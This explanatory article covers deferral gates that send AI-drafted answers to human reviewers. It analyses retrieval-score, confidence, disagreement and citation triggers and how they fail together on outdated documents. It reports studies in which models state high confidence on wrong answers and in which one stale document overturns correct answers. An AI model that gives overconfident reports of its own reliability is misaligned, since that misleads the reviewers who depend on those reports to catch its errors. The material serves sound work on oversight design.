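# Deferring AI answers to people: triggers from retrieval scores, disagreement and missing citations

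## What a deferral gate does and how it is scored

An organisation that uses a language model to answer questions can send out every draft answer directly, have a person read them all first, or release some and hold back the rest. A deferral gate is the rule that decides which drafts go out and which go to a human reviewer. It uses triggers, which are measurements that can fire on a given draft. If any trigger fires, the gate defers the draft to a reviewer. Otherwise, the draft goes out without review.

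Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model alone answers from what it learned in training. In RAG, a search program first finds the passages in a document collection that best match the question, and the model receives them together with the question. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) calls RAG the dominant approach for applications that need knowledge from outside the model's training data. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for public guidance, is a large working example. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it draws only on GOV.UK's own guidance, cites the pages it uses, and runs one set of checks on the question before drafting an answer and another on the answer afterwards.

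### One question, from search to release

The running example is an invented benefits office whose AI assistant drafts 1,000 answers a day. Of these, 100 are wrong, but nobody knows which, and the staff have time to review 200. Suppose a claimant asks how long they have to appeal a decision.

Before any question arrives, the system cuts the office's documents into short passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then turns the claimant's question into an embedding and gives each passage a retrieval score for how well it matches the question. In the pipeline that Leung and colleagues built, a second model re-ranks the best candidates, and only the top few go to the model that writes the answer. The system already has these scores before it drafts an answer, so the gate can use them as a trigger and send the question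 to a person if they are all poor.

Next, the model drafts an answer. The system may stop at one draft, or it may ask the same model several more times, or ask a different model, and measure how much the answers disagree. A trigger based on disagreement requires extra model calls for every question. Ordinary code can then inspect the draft, for instance to check whether it cites a passage and whether that passage exists. A trigger based on this check takes almost no computation. Finally, the gate releases the answer or defers it.

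Some organisations have no gate and review every answer. This is how the charity Citizens Advice uses Caddy, an assistant for its advisers. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reports in *Caddy* that, in early results from a randomised trial, 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass on without revision. A gate is meant to avoid reviewing those drafts while still sending the rest to a person.

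### Three kinds of wrong answer

The appeal question can go wrong in many ways. Three of them matter throughout, because triggers respond to them so differently.

A type A error happens when the collection lacks the rule needed to answer a question and the assistant writes something plausible instead of declining, as it should. In an example from Leung and colleagues' own test system, the question was how much a company had raised in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing.

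In a type B error, the model receives the right passage but misreads it. When asked what sentences two defendants had received, the same test system mixed up the facts of the two cases. This kind of error is common. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 31.0% of one RAG system's errors to the writing model, which had the correct evidence but still answered incorrectly, and another 32.5% to retrieval failures. When the search misses a passage that is in the collection, the model is in much the same position as in type A, but the fix is to improve the search rather than add a document.

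Type C is hard to catch because the search finds an outdated rule in the collection, the model repeats it accurately, and the citation is correct. If the appeal period went from 30 days to 60 last spring but the old page is still in the collection, a claimant on day 40 is told, with a citation, that it is too late to appeal. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses a change from 30 days to 60, to illustrate that the question is almost equally similar to both versions, so similarity alone cannot separate them. Leung and colleagues deliberately exclude faults in the documents from their sixteen error types, so a team working from that list would not look for type C.

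Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how readily models make this error. They collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and gave models the old document on questions that the same models answered correctly without it. One outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Among open models, the old document flipped 30% of Llama's answers and 37% of Qwen's when it simply appeared in the prompt, and 66% and 75% when the prompt also included an instruction to follow it. RAG prompts often include a similar instruction. GOV.UK Chat's, for example, is to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The instruction guards against type A errors but, judging by these figures, probably makes type C errors more likely.

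### When a review is worth its cost

Write p for the chance that a draft is wrong, L for the cost of a wrong answer that reaches a claimant, c for the cost of one review, and h for the reviewer's error rate, meaning the chance that the answer is still wrong after review. Releasing the draft costs p × L on average. Deferring it costs c + h × L, because the office pays for the review and some errors get through anyway. Deferral is the cheaper choice when

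p × L > c + h × L, that is, when p > h + c/L.

With c = 5, L = 100 and h = 0.03, the threshold is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, where both choices have an expected loss of 8. A draft with a 10% chance of being wrong should go to a person, while one with a 5% chance should go out. The office therefore knowingly accepts one wrong answer in twenty among drafts with a 5% chance of error.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow of IBM, whose 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* appears in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The paper is about pattern recognition, where a machine can reject an unclear pattern and leave it for manual inspection. The best threshold is (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c), where W_r is the cost of a rejection, W_e the cost of an error and W_c the cost of a correct reading. Setting W_c = 0, W_e = L and W_r = c + h × L gives the office's rule. Chow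 also proved that the threshold equals the rate at which errors fall as rejections rise. At a threshold of 0.08, deferring another 100 drafts removes about 8 errors and 92 correct answers from those released.

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of an error. It drops to 0.035 if a wrong answer costs 1,000 and rises to 0.28 if it costs 20. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 test questions its own error cost, derived from language-model judges that compared questions four at a time. Its best rule for when to answer has Chow's form, with a separate threshold for each question. Three of the 20 models tested got almost the same share of answerable questions right, between 60.4% and 61.0%, but their scores on a cost-weighted measure ranged from 0.75 to 0.82, where 1 is the best possible. The three also differed in how often they correctly declined questions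 with no answer, so differences in error cost do not explain the whole gap.

The formula does not account for the limit of 200 reviews a day. If more than 200 drafts have p above 0.08, the office can defer only the 200 riskiest, which raises the working threshold. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) treats this situation, in which the speed of human review limits how many cases can be deferred. The limit does not require a different kind of gate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that a fixed penalty per rejection, a maximum error rate among released answers and a minimum share of answers released all lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and cut the ranking at some point. The limit does change the value of a reviewer's time. If the riskiest draft that the office has to release has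 p = 0.15, one more review would avoid 12 in expected harm, at a cost of 5.

The gate doesn't need an exact p because it only splits ranked drafts at a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold p falls on. A trigger's score can therefore replace p without being a probability, as long as riskier drafts get higher scores.

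### Counting what the gate catches

Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction. Suppose the office's gate has a single trigger, and one day it fires on 200 drafts.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires, draft deferred | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Trigger silent, draft released | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong answers on which the trigger does not fire, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers on which it fires, 130 of 900, or 14.4%. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers without deferral, 80%. The released-error rate is the share of released answers that are wrong, 30 of 800, or 3.75%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), like most of the literature, calls this selective risk. A gate with several triggers also has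 an all-silent rate, the share of wrong answers on which no trigger fires. With one trigger, this equals the miss rate.

The released-error rate means little without coverage, because a gate can usually lower it just by deferring more. The rate also needs a baseline, such as deferring 200 drafts at random, which would leave it at about 10% because a random draw takes right and wrong answers in proportion. At the office's prices, the day in the table costs 4,600, with 1,000 for the reviews and 3,600 for 36 wrong answers (30 released by the gate and 6 missed by reviewers). Releasing everything would cost 10,000, and reviewing everything, if the staff had the time, would cost 8,000.

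These invented counts are close to a measured case. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports an error rate of 0.0731 on 1,218 test prompts, which implies about 89 errors. Keeping only the 80% of answers in which the model was most confident left 25 errors among 975 answers, a rate of 0.0256. The miss rate was therefore about 28%. The most confident 35% of answers contained no errors.

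### What a high AUROC can hide

Every figure in the table changes when the threshold moves, but AUROC measures how well the trigger ranks answers across all thresholds. It is the share of all possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the trigger scores the wrong answer as more suspect, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the same definition, but with scores for confidence instead of suspicion.

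Because AUROC is an average over pairs, it can be high even when the trigger completely misses a small group of errors. The office has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. Suppose that 10 of its wrong answers are type C, and that the trigger scores them as less suspect than every right answer but ranks the other 90 wrong answers perfectly. This is plausible because an outdated rule can match the question closely and carry a correct citation. The trigger then ranks 90 × 900 = 81,000 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.90. With 200 reviews, the office catches all 90 of the other errors and the released-error rate falls to 1.25%, so the gate looks excellent. Yet the office would have to review 990 drafts before it reached the first type C error.

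Another trigger could have the same AUROC of 0.90 with its failures spread evenly over all three error types. With that trigger, a few more reviews would catch a few more errors of each type. The difference between the two triggers shows up in the miss rate for each error type, not in AUROC, but calculating those miss rates requires labeling the errors by type first.

Confidence rankings can also become unreliable when the facts change over time. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proved that raising a confidence threshold never lowers the accuracy of the cases that pass it, provided that no band of cases just below a cut-off is more accurate than the cases above it. On film-recommendation data split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past observations violated that condition as often as random abstention did. Doku's systems rank items rather than write answers,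 but the problem resembles type C because the evidence was plentiful but old.

### Learned deferral

A single threshold treats h as the same for every case, although a reviewer may know appeals well and pensions badly. Learned deferral instead trains a model to estimate, for each case, how likely the human expert and the machine each are to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that if reviews cost nothing, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fee, so the cost of deferral has the same form as c + h × L, except that h varies with the case. If the office's reviewers err on 1% of appeal questions and 10% of pension questions, the thresholds become 0.06 for appeals and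 0.15 for pensions. When there are several experts, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, send each case wherever the expected loss plus the fee is lowest.

The office can gain more if it can also train the answering model. Mozannar and Sontag construct a case with two groups of data and a classifier too simple to fit both. The classifier is likely to do badly on both groups if it is trained alone, but if it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit one group and leave the other to an expert who handles that group perfectly.

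Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, object that the standard methods for learning a deferral rule need every expert to label the training cases, 8,000 per expert on the skin-lesion images they used, and need retraining when the experts change. The gain can also be very small. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, where deferred prompts went to a larger model rather than a person, a learned rule showed no detectable difference from a plain probability threshold at any of four deferral rates. The choice between the two models mattered for few prompts, so no rule could improve results much. An office that buys its language model from a vendor and whose reviewers change often will usually do better to start with a threshold and focus on the triggers.

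## Why a trigger can fail together with the answer it checks

The same cause can make an answer wrong and keep a trigger from firing. Such a cause is a shared failure mode. For example, the benefits office's outdated page on appeals makes the draft wrong, but it also gives the search a close match, the model good reason to be confident and the draft a real passage to cite. A gate with triggers on match score, model confidence and missing citations would still release the answer.

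A trigger adds less protection the more it shares with the answer it checks. Of the triggers, the model's own report of how sure it is shares the most with the answer.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The prompt tells the model to end its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the gate defers any draft that scores below a cut-off. This takes almost no extra compute. But the same network produces both the answer and the score from the same question and passages, so whatever led it to misread a passage also affects the score.

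*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents from six leading labs. When the evidence was buried, 167 wrong answers came with a confidence number. The number was about 80 or higher for 120 of them, so a gate with its cut-off at 80 would have missed about 72%. Only 15 had a number below 50. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. The office would take 98 to mean a 2% risk, well under its threshold of 8%, and release drafts with a real risk of about 18%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better, with stated confidence close to its accuracy on clean material and only somewhat too high when the evidence was buried.

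The trigger can still work when a model is overconfident, because the gate only has to rank the drafts. If a model stated 97 for its shaky answers and 99 for its solid ones, the office could set the cut-off at 98. The trigger fails when stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found this in five of six frontier models, whose stated confidence either had no relation to being correct or tended to be higher when they were wrong. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between models, so the number mostly showed which model had answered. The paper was a case study of one unusual task, guessing an author's age.

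*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 frontier models by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a calibrated-random baseline, in effect a guesser that states its true odds of being right. An office therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy that its confidence numbers are reliable.

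Some systems also expose the probability the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. If the model assigns 0.97 to "30" and 0.03 to "60", the entropy is 0.19 bits, while an even split gives 1 bit. A gate can defer drafts with high entropy instead of relying on the model's self-assessment.

Token probabilities often signal errors better than the confidence a model states. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong, and token entropy separates their right and wrong answers substantially better. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the worst failures came when a model's token probabilities were spread out and its accuracy was low, yet it still stated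 high confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this mismatch to the model's internal activity, where one direction carries a good estimate of whether the answer is right, but the stated confidence follows another direction almost at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

Training can fix some of this. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training for calibration cut the rate of wrong answers given with confidence above 0.5 by more than a factor of ten, without making the model reason worse. This is a good reason to keep self-reported confidence in a gate, at least for type B errors, where a model that misreads a passage may have some internal signal that its reading is unreliable.

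Training does much less for type C. It can bring out doubt that the model already has, but a model that has just read "30 days" on an official page has little reason to doubt it. Its token entropy will be low and its stated confidence high, and both are reasonable given what it has read. Only a model that happens to remember the newer rule has any doubt to express.

### Telling the model to abstain

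Many teams write the trigger into the prompt instead, telling the model to decline if the passages do not contain the answer. Setiawan (2026) tested this in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* by asking a model the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the supportive set, every passage contained the answer. In the missing set, none did, although the search had ranked all five highly. The misleading set had four passages without any answer and one in which the right answer was replaced with a wrong one of the same kind. In one example, the singer Tami Lynn's name was replaced with Anne Archer's and the rest of the passage was unchanged. The missing set imitates type A. The misleading set is close to type C, since a fluent and relevant passage supports a wrong answer and none of the other passages contradicts it.

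Setiawan ran three small open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from two public datasets. Of these questions, 532 allowed a clean swap. With the missing and misleading sets, the model should always abstain. The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over models and datasets.

| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
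| Instruction to abstain | under 1% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction, with reasoning first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with the model's memory | under 1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check of passages against that memory | under 1% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The instruction almost eliminates answers when the evidence is missing, but the models still answered 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. The instruction has the model judge whether the passages contain an answer, and the misleading passages do contain one. Having the model reason step by step about whether the passages contain an answer changed little.

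The last two policies ask the model again without any passages, so that it answers from memory. One abstains if a confident answer from memory differs from the answer based on the passages. This stops most of the misleading cases, but it also discards most answers when the passages are good, because a small model's memory is often wrong. The other uses a separate language model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, to compare each passage with the remembered answer. It keeps more good answers, but it can still fail together with the answer it checks. If the model's memory and the misleading passage give the same wrong answer, the check finds no contradiction. Setiawan offers both policies as diagnostic tools, not as safeguards to deploy.

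Larger models might be better at abstaining when they should, but Setiawan did not test any. The nearest evidence on a frontier model comes from Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, who found that one outdated document led GPT-5.5 to change most of its correct medical answers. They counted changed answers, not abstentions, but their result gives no reason to expect that size alone would fix the problem.

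### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

If a model cannot be trusted to check itself, the natural remedy is a second check, built separately. Engineers of safety-critical software have tried this since the 1970s, calling it N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and a vote settles disagreements. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

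Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

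Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 joint failures, a tenth as many. The excess is 100.51 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

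The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching does not explain them. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong once the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. That omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

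Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were written in a casual classroom process. Avizienis conjectured that his own, stricter design rules would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on average on 0.07% of inputs, less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that the UCLA study cited against them had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures coincided more often than chance, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Finally, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since collected the same kind of data on 20 programs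 written with methods close to UCLA's, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics were partly right about the size of the problem. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compared the later experiments and found fewer shared faults where the development rules were stricter. In a flight-control experiment of that kind, no similar fault appeared in more than 2 of 12 versions, and a voting group of three failed on average about 13 times less often than a single version. In the NASA experiment, the improvement was only about fourfold. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority-voting groups of three programs from Knight and Leveson's own experiment were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. So a second check is usually worth having, but multiplying the two failure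 rates does not give a reliable estimate of how often both checks fail together.

### The arithmetic of joint silence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even when their authors share nothing. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the rate of joint failure is

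E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the two programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be only the first term. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so joint failures are usually more common than that. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and the other program is more likely to fail on it too. The effect can be large. In an invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%.

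Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different methods, each with its own hard inputs. Their result carries over directly to triggers. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that two triggers stay silent on a particular wrong answer x. If one trigger's silence on x says nothing further about the other's, both are silent with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaged over all wrong answers, the all-silent rate of the pair is

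E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a,b).

The covariance is the average of (a − E[a]) × (b − E[b]). It is positive when the triggers tend to miss the same errors and negative when each tends to catch errors the other misses.

Suppose half of the office's 100 daily errors come from missing rules (type A) and half from misread passages (type B). A retrieval trigger is good at catching type A errors and bad at catching type B, while a disagreement trigger is the reverse. The rates below are invented.

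| Chance of silence | Type A | Type B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval trigger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement trigger | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Both of these | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Two retrieval triggers | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

If the two triggers in the mixed pair failed independently, they would both miss 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 of the errors. The real rate is 0.08, because the covariance of their misses is −0.12, so the office releases 8 wrong answers a day instead of 20. Two retrieval triggers with the same profile would both miss 0.25 of the errors if they were independent, but the real rate is 0.41. The second retrieval trigger reduces the missed errors only from 50 to 41, and nearly all of those 41 are misread passages. The office should therefore look for triggers that are weak on different errors, because they can miss fewer errors together than independent triggers would.

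Now suppose 10 of the 100 errors are type C, which come from outdated pages and never set off either trigger, and the other 90 split evenly between types A and B. The mixed pair then misses 17 errors instead of 8, including all 10 of type C. Two independent triggers would miss 25, so the pair still looks better than independent even though it never catches a type C error.

Measurements of real fault detectors show the same arithmetic. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway-signalling programs. Of these students, 27 read the code and 36 tested it. In one program, readers missed 44.0% of the faults on average and testers missed 49.3%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%, but the actual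 figure was 17.9%. Two readers would have missed 25.3% and two testers 32.9%. In the other program, the covariance was slightly positive, and the mixed pair missed 19.9% rather than the predicted 19.4%, but that was still fewer than two readers or two testers would have missed.

Negative covariance can also be very strong. Bishop describes pairs of faulty reactor-protection programs in which one program's fault, when it affected the output, always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two programs never failed together.

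The office's calculation also assumes that all errors of one type are equally hard to catch. If some misread passages are harder than others for both triggers, the mixed pair's miss rate is higher than 0.08. Littlewood and colleagues checked for this effect by sorting the signalling faults into two classes, and found almost no covariance within either class, which they call surprising. The same grouping made repeated use of one method look better than it was, because it ignored the variation within each class. The miss rate for two identical retrieval triggers is therefore at least 0.41.

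Negative covariance does not guarantee that a mixed pair is best, because the strength of each trigger also matters. Littlewood and colleagues assumed a different mix of faults, for which testing was clearly the stronger method, and estimated that two rounds of testing would miss 19.2% of them, while one round of each method would miss 19.4%.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn that nobody can simply assume a level of dependence between software versions. It has to be measured. Measuring it is hard for software, because nobody writes 27 versions of a real control system. It is much easier for a gate, since the office can run every trigger on the same sample of known errors and count how often they fail to fire on the same error.

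### What each trigger depends on

Before it has those counts, the office can look for shared failure modes by listing what each trigger reads and which systems it runs on. Two triggers that read the same passages can both go wrong if the passages are bad, and two that run on the same model can repeat the same misreading. Resampling, which asks the same model the question several times, doesn't solve this, because the model can give the same wrong answer every time. Using a second model only partly reduces the dependence, since different language models make some of the same mistakes.

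Almost every trigger in the table misses an outdated page, because their usual inputs don't show that the page is out of date. A fixed check can catch it if the office records when each rule was replaced. Otherwise, a trigger needs another source, such as a second collection or a model trained on the newer rule. The last three columns are judgements based on each trigger's inputs, not measured rates.

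| Trigger | What it reads | Machinery | Type A: rule missing | Type B: passage misread | Type C: rule outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Question, passages, own draft | The answering model | Often, if told to abstain | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Retrieval score | Question and passages, not the draft | Embedding model and re-ranker | Often, unless a passage is on topic but lacks the rule | No | No, because old and new versions score alike |
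| Resampling | Question, passages, several drafts | The answering model, run repeatedly | Sometimes, if the invented answers vary | Often, if the misreadings vary | Rarely |
| Second model | Question, usually the same passages, the draft | Another model, perhaps with similar training data | Sometimes | Often | Only if it knows the newer rule or reads other documents |
| Fixed check | Draft, citation, document records | Ordinary code | If the draft lacks a valid citation | Rarely, because the citation is real | Only if the records show that the rule was replaced |

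## Triggers from retrieval scores and the retrieved text

A retrieval score is computed before the answer is drafted, so a misreading in the draft can't affect it. The score's usefulness as a trigger depends on how often poor scores precede wrong answers, which varies widely with the kind of question.

### How a dense retriever scores a passage

RAG systems commonly search with a dense retriever, which compares the embedding of the question with the embedding of each passage. It treats the two embeddings as vectors and scores the passage by how nearly they point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

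q·p / (|q| × |p|),

which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. With only two numbers per text, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.60. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers.

To use this as a trigger, the office picks a cut-off and defers any question whose best passage scores below it. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) notes that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, filter passages with a fixed cut-off like this. The system needs some test of this kind because a semantic search always returns its closest passages, even when nothing in the collection answers the question.

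But closeness mostly measures whether the question and the passage share a topic. Suppose the office sets its cut-off at 0.70, and a claimant asks how long she has to appeal a pension decision. The collection covers appeals only for housing benefit. The housing page is also about appeals, decisions and deadlines, so it might score 0.85. The trigger then doesn't fire, and the model drafts an answer that gives the housing deadline, a type A error. Retrievers learn from examples to place a question closer to its matching passage than to other passages, and nothing in that training explicitly marks "pension" as a condition the passage must meet.

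*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) shows the same thing with real questions. It describes a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device and searches 87 guideline documents. When asked how to treat a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the assistant found a passage on managing the condition and named specific drugs. When the question used "hyperemesis gravidarum" instead, a clinical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, it found a section defining the condition and an exercise in which students had to find out the treatment. The exercise closely matched the question but didn't contain the answer, and the assistant replied that the patient would be given "an antiemetic", without naming a drug.

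Some features of a text also raise its score without adding any evidence. According to *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026), a passage tends to score higher if it is short, reuses the question's exact words, puts the relevant information near the beginning or repeats the names of the main entities. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) combined several of these features in synthetic documents that did not contain the answer. Retrievers selected a document that did contain the answer over one of these less than 10% of the time.

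Another bias could give a wrong answer a high retrieval score. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared passages that differed only in the answer they named. Across eight retrievers, passages scored higher when they named the answer that the retriever's own underlying model rated as likely. This happened even when the passage stated the wrong relation, such as where someone died instead of where they were born. If the answering model has learned the same expectation from similar training data, one popular misconception could produce both the wrong answer and the high score. The paper tested only the retrievers, not the answering models.

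### Two lists with the same top score

Holdcroft and colleagues tested the top score on 11 retrievers and 28 datasets. They counted a search as successful if at least one relevant document was among the first 25, and measured how well the score separated successful searches from failed ones. In four datasets, a close match in meaning was usually enough to make a document relevant. In the other 24, documents also had to satisfy a condition about time or a chain of logic. The ranges below run from the worst retriever to the best.

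| Kind of question | AUROC of top score | AUROC of score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by meaning | 0.583–0.754 | 0.626–0.805 |
| Conditions about time | 0.472–0.649 | 0.526–0.709 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.520–0.611 | 0.605–0.653 |

On the reasoning questions, the top score performs close to random guessing for every retriever. The score gap in the last column is the top score minus the score of the 25th passage (s₁ − s_k, with k = 25). A large gap suggests that one passage fits much better than the rest, and a small gap suggests that the search found many passages on the topic but none that stands out.

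Two invented lists of five scores show how this works.

| | Scores | Top score | Gap, s₁ − s₅ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.85, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.108 |
| Search 2 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.014 |

A cut-off on the top score treats both searches alike. A rule that defers answers when the gap is under 0.10 releases the first and defers the second. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, separates them just as clearly. Holdcroft and colleagues tried five such statistics, including the standard deviation multiplied by the top score. On the reasoning questions, all five came within about 0.02 AUROC of one another for any given retriever, so an office can pick whichever is easiest to calculate.

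The gap can also cause false alarms. If the office has copied its appeal rule onto 30 pages, the top 25 scores will be nearly equal and the trigger will fire on an easy question. The gap also does little against type C, because when only the outdated page remains in the collection, its score can exceed the others by as much as a current page's would.

Finding a relevant document doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so Holdcroft and colleagues also ran the whole pipeline on 1,384 reasoning questions. They instructed a Qwen model to answer from the top five documents and not to refuse, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The results are averages over 14 retrievers.

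| Share of questions answered | Correct, ranked by top score | Correct, ranked by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

At 10% coverage, the gap beats the top score by 8.3 points, but the system defers nine out of ten questions and about a quarter of the answers it releases are still wrong. At 50% coverage, random deferral would miss 50% of the errors. By the figures in the table, the top score misses about 49% and the gap about 43%. The average AUROC for predicting correct answers was 0.513 for the top score and 0.573 for the gap.

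These were hard questions, and an office whose claimants mostly look up simple rules should see results nearer the first row of the earlier table. Results also depend on the retriever. With one called Qwen2, 65.8% of all answers were correct, but only 39.1% were correct among the 10% of questions with the highest top scores, so a high score made a correct answer less likely. Selecting questions by the gap instead raised the figure to 76.8%. With another retriever, RaDeR, the top score did better than the gap, at 72.5% against 66.7%. A team that borrows a cut-off, or even a choice of statistic, from a system with a different retriever may end up with a trigger that defers the answers more likely to be right.

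### Questions that need two passages

A search can return a strong match and still miss a fact the answer needs. This can happen with what researchers call multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one passage. To answer when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, the system needs one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another that gives his year of birth. A search for the question easily finds the first. The second may never mention the film, so the search can miss it even when the top score and the gap both look good.

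Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, built a retrieval confidence score for them. The pipeline searches once with the question, builds three follow-up queries, searches again, and has a language model judge 20 candidate passages. The score itself needs no model call. It takes nine inputs:

- from the first search, the top score, its lead over the second score, the average of the top three, the entropy of the scores, and the ratio of the top score to the average of the top 50;
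- from the follow-up search, the top score, its lead over the second, and the entropy;
- the number of words in the question.

Logistic regression gives each input a weight and converts the weighted sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), that the search found everything it needed. Bacellar fitted the weights on 486 questions from the MuSiQue dataset and tested them on 514 others. The search failed on 39.5% of the test questions, but on only 20.6% of the half with the highest confidence. Deferring the other half would therefore miss about 26% of the failures, compared with 50% if half the questions were deferred at random. The best rule based on one search statistic, the ratio of the top score to the average of the top 50, reduced the failure rate to 23.3%, which was most of the improvement achieved by the regression.

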